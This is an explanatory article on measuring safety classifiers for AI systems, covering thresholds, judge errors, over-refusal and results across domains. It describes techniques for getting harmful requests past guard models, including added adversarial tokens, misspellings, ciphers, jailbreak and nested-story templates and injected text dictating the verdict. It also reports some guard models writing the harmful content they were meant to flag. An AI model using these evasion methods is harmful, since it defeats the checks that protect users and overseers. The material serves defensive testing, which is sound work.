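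Kramár and colleagues also asked a Gemini model to hide each short attack in a story. The probe with short windows missed 42.46% of these, while prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.65%. The researchers say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. The main results cover only requests related to cyberattacks, so they don't show how well a probe would generalise to finance or to a chatbot's answers.

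### When the model underneath changes

An update to the chatbot can change the activations even if users' text stays the same. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied this risk with a linear classifier trained on embeddings of online comments, half of them toxic. The embeddings came from two Qwen language models, and each had length 1. The researchers kept the classifier fixed, added artificial perturbations to the test embeddings, and rescaled the resulting embeddings to length 1.

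They measured performance by ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. They report that ROC-AUC fell from about 0.85 to 0.50 at a change of σ = 0.02, which they describe as a shift of about one degree. In the detailed results, ROC-AUC is 0.4975 at σ = 0.028.

The one-degree figure doesn't match the formula for random noise in the paper. The following check is not part of the paper. The noise has a standard deviation of σ in each of 896 dimensions, so its typical length is

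$$\sigma\sqrt{d} = 0.02 \times \sqrt{896} \approx 0.60$$

Random noise in that many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the embedding. Adding noise of length 0.60 to an embedding of length 1 therefore turns the embedding by about 31 degrees. At σ = 0.028 the angle is about 40 degrees. A one-degree turn would require a σ of about 0.0006, far below the level at which the classifier failed.

The paper also tested two other kinds of change, for which the same σ gives very different angles:

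| Kind of change | Angle at σ = 0.02 | Angle at σ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise in every dimension | 31° | 77° |
| The same fixed shift for every text | 1.1° | 8.5° |
| Rotation towards a random orientation | 1.8° | 13.5° |

Sahoo and colleagues report that all three perturbations brought ROC-AUC to between roughly 0.46 and 0.52 at the maximum σ. This is surprising for the fixed shift, which should barely affect ROC-AUC. A shift in direction v changes every text's score by the same amount, σw · v. Subtracting 0.5 from scores of 0.9 and 0.6 doesn't change which is higher, and ROC-AUC depends only on that ranking. The shift can still ruin accuracy by pushing every text to one side of the threshold. Rescaling to length 1 affects some texts slightly more than others, but at σ = 0.02 it changes each vector's length by no more than about 2%. Either the experiment departed from the formula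 or some other effect caused the collapse, so the result needs independent replication.

The researchers' estimate for random noise doesn't predict a collapse at σ = 0.02 either. They calculate that the squared score is 2.79 times the variance of the noise, which they call close to the limit of reliability. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve, and 2.79 is the ratio for the average squared score, that much noise would lower ROC-AUC only from 0.85 to about 0.80.

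They also claim that instruction tuning, which trains a language model to follow requests, makes toxic and harmless texts harder to separate. One common measure of separation was 0.245 for the untuned model and 0.198 for the tuned one. However, the tuned model had 4 billion parameters and the untuned one 0.6 billion, so the comparison can't distinguish the effect of tuning from that of size.

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may move embeddings differently from the artificial changes in their experiment, and that the size of real changes is unknown. The experiment therefore can't show how often an update breaks a classifier.

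The basic concern still holds despite these problems, because ordinary training does not make a new version of a model store information in the same place as the old one. Suppose an update leaves the toy encoder's first number alone and reverses the sign of its second. The representation of "buy stolen cards" changes from (0.9, 0.6) to (0.9, −0.6). This change loses no information, so a retrained head could do as well as before, but the old head's score falls from 0.45 to −0.75. Other heads on the encoder may fail at the same time.

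An operator might not notice the loss of accuracy from the scores alone. In Sahoo and colleagues' test, average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73 while accuracy fell to 51.7%. The logistic function produces high confidence whenever a score is far from zero, even if the score is on the wrong side. Operators need texts with known labels to detect the failure.

Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining the classifier at every model update. The evidence more clearly supports retesting it, since some updates may leave it working. The retest should cover every head or probe that uses the changed model and include both ordinary labelled texts and a new search for edits.

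## How to score a stress test

Two testers can run the same attack on the same classifier and report very different success rates. The result depends on the threshold, on which texts they attack, on who checks the altered versions and on how long the search runs. Testers who settle these points in advance can't adjust them later to get a better score. A sound test has five steps:

1. Fix the written policy for each domain and label that domain's test texts under it.
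2. Set each domain's threshold at a stated false positive rate, using harmless texts kept out of the test.
3. Attack only texts that the classifier gets right in their original form.
4. Have people, or a judge model with known error rates, confirm that each successful alteration kept the correct label.
5. Report success as a curve against the attack budget, with the worst domain beside the average.

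### Labels and thresholds

When violations are rare, agreement between labellers and auditors is a poor check on the labels, because two people who mark everything harmless will agree while missing every violation. Markov and colleagues instead audited ten texts per category that labellers had marked as disallowed, to find false alarms, and ten that the model scored above 50%, to find violations the labellers had missed. They also split the data in half, trained a model on each half, and had it score the other. They then checked a sample of the texts where the model and the label disagreed, and if more than 30% were labelling mistakes, they relabelled all the disputed texts. These checks will still miss a disguised violation if both the labeller and the model rate it harmless.

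A single threshold for all domains can hide large differences between them. Suppose the raw scores of harmless messages follow a bell curve with a mean of −3 on the forum and −2 at the bank. Disallowed messages have a mean of 1 in both places, and every curve has a standard deviation of 1. If nine in ten harmless messages come from the forum, a threshold of −0.40 gives an overall false positive rate of about 1%. The table compares it with separate thresholds:

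| Domain and threshold | Harmless messages flagged | Disallowed messages caught |
|---|---|---|
| Forum, shared threshold of −0.40 | 0.5% | 92% |
| Bank, shared threshold of −0.40 | 5.5% | 92% |
| Forum, own threshold of −0.67 | 1.0% | 95% |
| Bank, own threshold of 0.33 | 1.0% | 75% |

With the shared threshold, the bank's false positive rate is nearly twelve times the forum's, even though the classifier seems equally good in both domains. When the false positive rates are equal, the classifier is clearly weaker at the bank. It is also easier to attack there, because a typical disallowed message needs to lose only 0.67 points to pass, compared with 1.67 on the forum.

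A threshold that gives 1% on one sample of harmless texts may give more on the next. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, controlled this with conformal calibration, which ranks each new text x against n harmless texts that played no part in training or tuning:

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{n + 1}$$

Here s(x) is the new text's score and s_i is the score of harmless text i. The classifier flags x if p(x) is at most the target rate. With 2,000 harmless texts and a target of 1%, it flags x only if at most 19 of them score at least as high as x. If new harmless texts come from the same source as the 2,000, the chance of flagging one is at most 1%. A target of 0.1% requires at least 999 harmless texts in each domain, because with fewer, p(x) is always above 0.1% and the classifier flags nothing.

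Bista and colleagues tested this on emails, using language models to detect phishing and spam. When they set a threshold for Claude Sonnet 4 in the usual way, aiming to flag 1% of legitimate emails, it flagged 4.0% of those in the test set. The model had returned only 11 different scores, so there were few places to put the threshold. Conformal calibration brought the rate down to 0.8% but lowered the share of phishing and spam caught from 93.8% to 87.5%. For GPT-4o, that share fell from 88.7% to 56.4%. Averaging three randomised runs gave GPT-4o finer scores and raised the share caught to 73.2%, at a false positive rate of 0.5%.

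The threshold shouldn't depend on the attack results either. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a test of guardrails for AI agents, set its threshold using only legitimate replies, by a rule fixed before data collection. Kang and colleagues note that some commercial services, including Azure Content Safety and Bedrock Guardrail, return no score. Testers can't set a threshold for these services, so they can only measure the false positive rate in each domain and report it beside the attack results.

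Thresholds also go out of date when the underlying model changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts and kept them fixed while public language models were updated. In 10 of 18 comparisons the false positive rate at least doubled, and in one it fell by at least half. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. ROC-AUC, which depends only on ranking, never changed by more than 0.0058. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts, which required no new labels, brought the rate back to its target in all nine comparisons of the study's first phase.

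### How many flags are correct

Low base rates make most flags false alarms, and self-harm appeared in only 0.04% of OpenAI's sampled prompts. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of the self-harm prompts and flags 1% of the rest. In a million prompts, it correctly flags 360 of the 400 that contain self-harm and wrongly flags 9,996 of the other 999,600. The share of correct flags is

$$\frac{360}{360 + 9{,}996} \approx 3.5\%$$

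Bista and colleagues measured how the base rate affects the precision of a BERT classifier. When about half the emails in the test set were bad, 99.2% of its flags were correct. This fell to 70.7% when they reduced the share of bad emails to 2%.

Moderators watching the number of flags could easily miss an attack. With the same figures, if attackers halved the share of self-harm prompts caught, the classifier would flag 10,176 prompts instead of 10,356, a drop of less than 2%.

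### Harmless texts that look harmful

No attack can get a disallowed text past a classifier that flags everything, so the test also needs harmless texts that are hard to recognise as harmless. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, pairs 500 harmful prompts with 500 harmless ones on similar subjects. For example, one harmful prompt is a request to replay a famous robbery with modern technology, including how the robbers disable the security systems. The harmless prompt paired with it is a request only for an account of the robbery.

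FORTRESS gives each chatbot two scores. For the risk score, a panel of language models answers four to seven yes-or-no questions about each reply to a harmful prompt, and the score is the average percentage of "yes" answers. The over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless prompts that the chatbot refuses. Of 26 models from 2024 and 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score, 14.09, but refused 21.8% of harmless prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused only 1.4% but had a risk score of 66.29. On Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard, which adds private prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 share first place on risk, with overlapping margins of error. A ranking by risk alone would not show that Claude refused 21.07% of harmless prompts and o3 only 7.42%.

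These scores describe whole chatbots, so they don't show how well any one classifier works. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which pairs routine and harmful biology tasks, counts blocks by the provider's safety filter separately from refusals by the model. In most of the set-ups it tested, the filter stopped more requests than the model did. To score a filter, a tester has to record which component stopped each request.

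Testers also can't use the over-refusal score as the false positive rate in the calculation for a million prompts, because its harmless prompts are much closer to the borderline than ordinary traffic. They need to write new pairs for each domain as well. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), an English and Korean version, changes local references as well as the language, for example by replacing the American site Groom Lake with South Korea's Anheung Test Site.

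The tester should also attack harmless inputs, because someone could post altered images, like those in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, that cause a guard model to reject requests from anyone who reuses them.

### Attacking only correct decisions

If a classifier already misses a disallowed text, the attacker doesn't need to change it. Counting that text as a successful attack would mix ordinary error with the effect of the edits. *UnsafeBench* (2024), a test of image classifiers, avoided this by drawing samples of 500 images that each classifier had labelled correctly.

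However, classifiers then face different sets of texts, and a poor classifier may be left with only the easiest ones. Suppose two classifiers each receive the same 1,000 disallowed texts:

| | Flags originally | Attack succeeds on | Attack success rate | Still flagged under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 600 | 60 | 10% | 540 |
| Classifier B | 950 | 190 | 20% | 760 |

Classifier A has the lower attack success rate, but Classifier B stops many more disallowed texts. Reports should therefore give both the attack success rate and the share of disallowed texts caught before the attack.

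### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

A tester who has measured how often a judge model wrongly approves or rejects altered texts can correct the reported rate. Let q₁ be the share of still-disallowed texts that the judge approves as disallowed, and q₀ the share of texts that no longer break the policy that it rejects. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a standard formula to estimate the true share θ from the share p that the judge approves:

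$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

For example, if a judge with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7 approves 120 of the 200 altered texts that get past an old classifier, p is 0.6 and θ is 0.5, so about 100 are real successes. If the judge approves 36 of the 100 that get past a new classifier, θ is 0.1 and only about 10 are real. The new classifier reduced successes by 70% according to the judge's counts, but by 90% after correction. This judge overstates the true share whenever it is below 75%, and the overstatement grows as the share falls, so the judge's errors distort the results most for a strong classifier.

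The correction is also uncertain. If the tester estimated q₁ and q₀ from 100 human-labelled texts of each kind, Lee and colleagues' 95% interval for the new classifier's θ runs from 0% to about 30%.

Estimates of judge error vary widely. In *FORTRESS*, people agreed with 92% of the panel's positive answers, and the panel found 94% of the cases that people had marked positive. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that four widely used judges were only slightly better than chance at identifying harmful chatbot replies produced by attacks. Its human labellers checked 6,642 replies that another judge had called harmful and, by the paper's counts, agreed on only 1,437, or 22%. The paper reports that share as 78%, apparently by mistake.

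Differences between the two studies probably explain much of the gap. Knight and colleagues gave their judges specific questions written for each prompt. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used only replies that one judge had already rated harmful, which left out the plain refusals that any judge would recognise. Its near-chance result therefore applies to difficult cases, but attacks that generate many candidates produce such cases. One attack in the study tried each request up to 10,000 times and selected the reply that a judge rated most harmful. In one comparison, this attack had the highest reported success rate, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of the judge's harmful ratings that were correct.

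Adding judges doesn't reliably solve the problem. On several kinds of request, the four judges almost all agreed and were still wrong. Judges' mistakes can also make an attack look weaker than it is. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of harmful replies could raise the share a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points.

These studies tested judges of chatbot replies, so their error rates don't apply directly to edited user messages. But they show that a judge's accuracy depends on the material. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of estimated judge errors for several models without justification. For a safety classifier, the human-labelled sample should cover each attack and domain, since both affect the text the judge reads.

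### Success against budget

To draw a curve of success against budget, the tester runs each attack up to a high limit and records the number of queries at the first confirmed success for each text. The curve then shows the share of texts broken within any smaller budget, without a new run. The table gives invented results for the forum and bank:

| Queries allowed per text | Forum | Bank | Average |
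|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 1% | 3% |
| 100 | 12% | 10% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 15% | 45% | 30% |

If the test stopped at 100 queries, the forum would wrongly appear to be the weaker domain. An operator who blocks users after ten attempts may care most about the top row, if attackers can't open new accounts or practise on a copy of the classifier.

A flat curve may mean that the search can't find the remaining failures, rather than that the remaining texts are safe. In *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (2021), random search and TextFooler levelled off as the budget grew, while other searches kept finding new failures. The researchers concluded that 2,000 queries were enough to compare methods, because the ranking of the attacks stayed the same. This doesn't show that 2,000 are enough to measure the success rate. Tamber and colleagues showed that testing with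 a small budget can greatly exaggerate the benefit of training.

When testers use several attacks, they should count a text as broken if any attack succeeds, and add up the queries from all the attacks. Three attacks that each break 30% of texts may together break anywhere from 30% to 90%, depending on how much they overlap.

The worst domain's figure needs care too, because it is the highest of several noisy measurements. If the true success rate is 10% in all six domains and the tester attacks 100 texts in each, the highest measured rate will average about 14%. Attacking fresh texts in the apparent worst domain shows whether it really is worse.

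### What zero successes prove

Suppose a tester makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate is u, the chance of this result is (1 − u)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

$$u = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1.0\%$$

Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer. A success rate just below 1% would still be serious if attackers can keep trying, because 100 independent attempts at 1% each give a 63% chance of at least one success.

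The bound applies to each domain only if the tester made 300 attempts there. If the tester splits 300 attempts evenly across six domains, the bound for each domain is about 5.8%. The attempts must also be independent. If they consist of 30 attacks in ten wordings each, and all the wordings of an attack succeed or fail together, they count as only 30 attempts and the bound is 9.5%.

When some attacks succeed, testers can account for the dependence between related attempts by resampling them as a group. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* resampled twelve ways of framing an attack, keeping all six variants of each together. Resampling doesn't help when no attack succeeded, because every new sample also contains only failures.

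The 1% bound from 300 independent attempts applies only to the group of attacks the tester sampled from. If all 300 were synonym swaps, it doesn't cover misspellings or paraphrases.

### Fixed lists and adaptive attackers

Many tests reuse a published list of attacks, which has the same limitation. Those attacks worked against earlier systems, and the developer may have trained on them. Suppose the list contains only "buy taken plastic", which gets past the toy classifier. The operator adds a rule that flags any message containing both *taken* and *plastic*, and the attack success rate on the list drops from 100% to zero. But "buy stolen cards please" still scores −0.05 and passes.

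An adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes the attack to suit it, for example by rewording a request to get past erase-and-check or adjusting the temperature of an overconfident classifier. If the operator corrects spelling before classification, the attacker runs every candidate through the same correction during the search. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of 12 published defences for language models, although the original papers for most of those defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

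Adaptive tests are harder to compare than fixed lists because their results depend on the attackers' skill. A report should state what the attackers knew about the defence, how many queries and hours they used, and which approaches failed. Fixed lists are still useful for checking a classifier after an update, since they take little effort to run and a failure on an attack the classifier used to catch is clear evidence that something got worse.

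## What tests across domains have found

Tests in several domains have consistently found that a safety classifier's score in one domain poorly predicts its score in another. The evidence on why is less consistent, and some of the largest differences in score come partly from how researchers built the test sets.

### Eight domains with written policies

The broadest of these tests is PolyGuard, which Kang and colleagues based on more than 150 policy documents. (One version of their paper calls it GuardSet-X, and an unrelated multilingual moderation model is also called PolyGuard.) It covers social media, human resources, finance, law, education, code generation, cybersecurity and general regulation (the EU's AI Act and its data protection law, GDPR). It has over 100,000 texts, but 84,412 are from social media, so an average over all texts would mostly reflect that domain.

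Language models produced most of this material. They first condensed the policies into more than 1,000 rules. For each rule, a model with weak safety training wrote texts that broke it, imitating posts on the platform or workplace emails. In several domains, a model was also prompted to make each unsafe text safe with as few edits as possible, so a request for help with harassment might become a request for help preventing it. The two texts in each pair share most of their words, which makes them hard to tell apart by vocabulary alone.

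Kang and colleagues ran 19 classifiers on these texts and scored them by F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The table shows F1, multiplied by 100, for four of the classifiers. LLM Guard here uses GPT-4o to make its decisions.

| Test set | Llama Guard 4 | Granite Guardian 3B | WildGuard | LLM Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media, messaging | 62.1 | 71.1 | 76.0 | 76.8 |
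| EU AI Act | 5.3 | 67.9 | 56.6 | 50.8 |
| GDPR | 6.0 | 78.2 | 66.4 | 74.5 |
| Human resources, service companies | 36.3 | 80.1 | 77.0 | 71.2 |
| Finance | 58.5 | 90.4 | 86.5 | 85.9 |
| Law | 56.6 | 80.2 | 76.4 | 71.0 |
| Education | 33.5 | 80.0 | 69.4 | 62.9 |
| Code | 39.0 | 63.8 | 55.0 | 49.0 |
| Cybersecurity | 83.5 | 85.0 | 80.2 | 83.9 |

Llama Guard 4 did nearly as well as the others on cybersecurity but caught only 3.8% of AI Act violations. Such violations can look like ordinary business. In one example the researchers gave the model that wrote the texts, a technology executive asks for help with a product that rates citizens' trustworthiness. The request contains no threat, insult or malware, so a classifier trained on those has little to recognise. IBM's Granite Guardian 3B is more consistent, but its scores range from 90.4 on finance to 63.8 on code.

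PolyGuard has about as many safe texts as unsafe ones. If that holds in every domain, a classifier that flags every text as unsafe would have an F1 of 66.7 (50% precision and 100% recall). None of the 19 classifiers reached that score on code, and only Granite Guardian 3B did on the AI Act.

A classifier that guesses can also get a higher F1 than one that flags text cautiously. Kang and colleagues conclude that larger classifiers aren't always better, partly because the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 averaged 48.5 and the 8-billion-parameter version averaged 42.3. But the smaller model's F1 and recall imply that only about half its flags were correct in every domain, as random guessing would achieve. The larger model scored 81.6 on cybersecurity, so it could clearly distinguish some violations from harmless texts, but it missed most violations in several other domains. Granite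 Guardian supports their conclusion better, with an average of 77.4 for the smaller model and 74.9 for the larger one.

Newer versions of a classifier may recognise more kinds of violation without getting better at all the kinds that earlier versions recognised. Under Instagram's rules, the average F1 score rose from 29.4 for the first Llama Guard to 60.5 for the fourth, and the score for misinformation rose from 4.5 to 69.2. The score for hate speech peaked at 77.7 with the third version and fell to 73.4 with the fourth.

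### The same domains under attack

Kang and colleagues then added misleading text to the unsafe examples. The additions included statements that the classifier's list of risks had changed, unrelated puzzles for it to solve, and instructions on which verdict to give. GPT-4o rewrote the additions repeatedly, using the classifier's responses as feedback. The original text stayed intact, so these attacks are less likely than word swaps to change the correct label.

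They attacked five of the strongest classifiers, using only texts that all five had flagged in their original form. This lets every classifier face the same texts, but it removes any violation subtle enough to fool even one of them. These are the attack success rates on six of the eleven test sets, with the average over all eleven:

| Classifier | Finance | Law | EU AI Act | Education | Code | GDPR | Average |
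|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 3.6% | 3.8% | 31.5% | 26.8% | 21.3% | 35.6% | 19.8% |
| LLM Guard | 33.2% | 38.8% | 78.1% | 85.4% | 99.0% | 99.1% | 64.5% |
| Aegis Defensive | 42.0% | 55.5% | 55.9% | 89.2% | 43.5% | 88.4% | 67.7% |
| MD-Judge 2 | 58.8% | 52.9% | 64.1% | 87.1% | 97.0% | 91.9% | 77.6% |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 84.2% | 86.3% | 67.4% | 99.7% | 99.0% | 96.6% | 92.8% |

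WildGuard resisted attacks far better than the other classifiers, but attacks on it still succeeded ten times as often on GDPR as on finance. An operator who knew only its average attack success rate of 19.8% would underestimate the risk in a product that handles personal data.

Scores on unaltered text didn't predict how well the classifiers withstood the attack. Granite Guardian 5B had an F1 of 85.0 on finance, but the attack got 84.2% of the finance texts past it. All five classifiers scored higher on GDPR than on code before the attack, yet the attack succeeded more often on GDPR, averaging 82% across the five compared with 72% on code.

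Attacks also succeeded much less often on practices the AI Act bans outright, such as subliminal manipulation, than on those it regulates less strictly. WildGuard's failure rate on the banned practices was close to zero. Kang and colleagues suggest this is because severe violations are clearer and developers train less on milder ones. Both explanations are plausible, but they tested the effect of severity only on the AI Act texts, so it may not hold for the other domains.

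The attacks covered only disallowed texts, so they don't show how often a strange ending would get a harmless message flagged.

### What language-model labels can support

The labels in PolyGuard come largely from the instructions that produced the texts. If the researchers asked a model for a text that breaks a rule, the text counts as unsafe. They often asked for subtle violations, which makes it more likely that some of these texts don't break the rule. Texts labeled safe may also be mislabeled, because a rewrite with minimal edits may keep enough of the original request for a moderator to disallow it.

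If one label in ten were wrong among both the safe and the unsafe texts, a perfect classifier would have an F1 of 90. Label errors on that scale can't explain Llama Guard 4's score of 5.3, but they could easily reverse the ranking of two classifiers whose scores differ by a few points.

To make some of the safe conversations about general regulation, the researchers took a harmful request and had a model write an answer that followed the rules without openly refusing. Whether a classifier should flag such a conversation depends on whether it is meant to judge the request or the answer.

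Comparisons between domains are also less reliable than comparisons between classifiers, because the researchers used different methods to make the texts for each domain. For finance and law, a model wrote five malicious and five harmless requests per rule, then reworded the malicious ones to sound beneficial. For GDPR, the model worked from court cases. For the AI Act, it used the legal text and an online questionnaire that companies can use to check their obligations. Insecure code came from published lists of common software weaknesses. Granite Guardian's 27-point gap between finance and code may therefore reflect these different methods as well as the subjects.

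Kang and colleagues acknowledge that most of their policies come from Western institutions and global platforms. Language models also generated the texts, so the rule-breaking in them may differ from what a bank's customers or a forum's users write.

### Misspellings, disguises and added tokens

*On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2025) used fewer texts but more kinds of alteration. The researchers tested 15 classifiers, two of which were the same general language model with different instructions, on 100 plainly dangerous requests and 100 harmless ones. The harmless requests let them check whether a classifier that still caught altered dangerous requests was detecting the danger or just flagging any unusual text.

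The researchers made one typing error in each important word, or disguised those words, for example by dropping the vowels and inserting punctuation. They also encoded whole requests with simple ciphers and rewrote requests by hand in indirect language. One of the stronger attacks used gradients to find a few tokens that made a classifier miss the request when added to the end of it. The table gives the share of dangerous requests that five of the classifiers missed. For typing errors and disguised words, the attacker picks the best variant for each request.

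| Classifier | Unaltered | Typing errors | Disguised words | Indirect wording | One added token | Four added tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 8% | 50% | 65% | 50% | 97% | 100% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 1% | 20% | 32% | 32% | 54% | 100% |
| Llama Guard Defensive | 0% | 24% | 30% | 21% | 15% | 81% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 28% | 48% | 64% | 49% | 61% | 97% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 1% | 5% | 4% | 6% | 13% | 98% |

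Adding a single token got an average of 44.5% of dangerous requests past the 15 classifiers. This matters in practice because Llama Guard 3 8B alone accounted for 56% of guard-model downloads from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, as of February 2025. Erase-and-check would undo even the four-token additions with four extra runs per message.

The Granite Guardian models appear to withstand spelling changes, but they also flag many harmless requests whose spelling has been changed. Granite Guardian 3.1 8B flagged 1% of harmless requests in their original form, 10% to 27% with typing errors, 49% without vowels and 92% when lookalike characters replaced some letters. It had apparently learned to treat odd spelling as suspicious. These false alarms may be tolerable on a help desk where nobody disguises harmless words, but they are a serious problem on a forum where people write carelessly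 or in slang.

Ciphers had a similar effect. Llama Guard Defensive couldn't decode Morse code and flagged every request written in it, dangerous or harmless. Most other classifiers couldn't decode it either, but they let both kinds of request through.

Bassani and Sanchez also placed the requests inside 84 jailbreak templates, ready-made texts that users share for tricking chatbots. Llama Guard 3 8B missed only 10% of the resulting prompts. But each of the 100 requests got past it in at least one template, so an attacker who could try all 84 would have succeeded with every request.

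Another kind of template hides the request in a story within a story. The published versions barely increased the miss rates of the Granite and ShieldGemma models. But when the researchers reworded the template while keeping its logic, and used the most effective story for each request, the four Granite models missed between 29% and 98% of requests and the two ShieldGemma models missed 80% and 87%. The Granite models had also flagged nearly all harmless requests inside most of the published stories, so they had probably learned to treat those templates, or very similar ones, as a sign of an attack.

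With only 100 dangerous requests, small differences between classifiers mean little. The researchers also warn that good results are weaker evidence than bad ones, because these requests are so blatant.

### Public prompts and new ones

The reworded template points to a wider problem called benchmark contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes the texts later used to test it, or close copies of them. The model can then score well by reproducing memorized answers. Even if developers leave the test out of the training data, they can raise a classifier's score by training it on similar public prompts. The classifier then gets better at handling that kind of prompt, but not necessarily at judging other text.

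Young tested ten classifiers on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. Of these prompts, 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, 85.3%, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on new ones.

That comparison overstates the effect for some classifiers because a larger share of the public prompts were harmless. By the study's totals, about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A classifier that labelled every prompt harmless would be right on 38% of the public prompts and 7% of the new ones, without having memorised any.

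The last two columns below use the study's figures to estimate the share of harmful prompts that each classifier caught, a fairer comparison that is not in the paper. The estimates are ranges because a classifier may have been right on anywhere from none to all of the ten harmless new prompts.

| Classifier | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
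| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard, 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2, 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

For Llama Guard 3 8B, the reported drop of 26 points disappears. It caught about a fifth of harmful public prompts and roughly the same share of new ones. The first three classifiers got much worse, and Qwen3Guard still has the largest drop. Young estimates a margin of error of about 8 points for the new sample, which is small, but a drop of more than 50 points is far larger than that.

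Contamination could explain that drop, and outsiders can't easily rule it out. According to *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning models, Alibaba trained Qwen3Guard on 1.19 million samples of its own data. The results with reworded templates also show that some classifiers recognise published attacks by their wording.

But the new prompts also seem harder. Many present a harmful request as academic research or a company's security check, and the ten classifiers together got 96.8% of the business prompts wrong. The same classifiers also did poorly on some public prompts, getting 57% wrong in a collection of real jailbreaks that users had posted online in 2022 and 2023.

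Some of the labels are doubtful too. Young's examples of borderline prompts include a request for ordinary safety advice about which household chemicals people should never mix. Young apparently expected classifiers to refuse the borderline prompts, because the study counts nearly all errors on them as harmful prompts let through. In other new prompts, customers ask for refunds outside a shop's return period. A shop might forbid its chatbot to grant these, but a classifier trained to find violence or fraud is right to pass them. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, so they applied much the same standard, but the classifiers may have been trained to apply a different one.

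The drop is therefore good evidence that 91.0% overstates how well Qwen3Guard handles unfamiliar requests, but only weak evidence that the test prompts were in its training data. Young also says the study can't prove contamination. A better test would reword the public prompts without changing their meaning and label both versions under the classifier's own policy. A large drop on the reworded prompts would then suggest that the classifier had memorised the original wording, since the difficulty and the labelling rules would be about the same.

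The study also found that a classifier's instructions can affect its accuracy. ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% across seven instruction templates, while Qwen3Guard's varied by only one percentage point. Two studies using different templates can therefore report different results for the same model, even if neither made a mistake.

Two classifiers sometimes gave no verdict. Nvidia's Nemotron guard answered 13.6% of the prompts as if it were a chatbot, and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B did so for 11.1%. In some cases they wrote the harmful content they were supposed to detect. An encoder that outputs only scores can't fail this way, but a language model fine-tuned to write "safe" or "unsafe" still can. An operator can limit the damage by blocking a message whenever the output isn't a valid verdict and never showing that output to the user.

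### Unfamiliar sources and newer classifiers

Classifiers can also perform much worse on texts from an unfamiliar source, even if nobody has tried to make those texts harder. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) combines nine existing collections into a benchmark of 32,460 texts with 15 unsafe categories. Three language models labelled every text. The researchers accepted the 20,133 labels on which all three agreed and had people decide the other 12,327. This focuses human effort on the texts where the models disagree, but any mistake that all three share stays in the data.

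They fine-tuned several classifiers on part of seven collections and tested them on the rest. They also tested them on two collections that they had kept out of training, one of conversations with a chatbot and the other from OpenAI's moderation work. These are the results for three single classifiers and for a system the researchers built themselves:

| Classifier after fine-tuning | Accuracy, familiar | F1, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | F1, unfamiliar |
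|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 89.0% | 91.3 | 81.5% | 36.9 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 88.2% | 90.5 | 84.8% | 66.1 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 88.6% | 90.9 | 83.9% | 65.6 |
| RouteGuard, 8B | 89.2% | 91.5 | 87.1% | 66.3 |

F1 fell partly because unsafe texts were less common in the unfamiliar collections. The accuracy and F1 figures imply that unsafe texts made up at least 57% of the familiar test set but less than a quarter of the unfamiliar one. Qwen3Guard also missed a larger share of the unsafe texts. The same figures imply that it caught only about 23% to 35% of those from unfamiliar sources, compared with at least 84% from familiar ones. Someone choosing between Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard by their scores on familiar sources would have picked the one that did much worse on unfamiliar sources.

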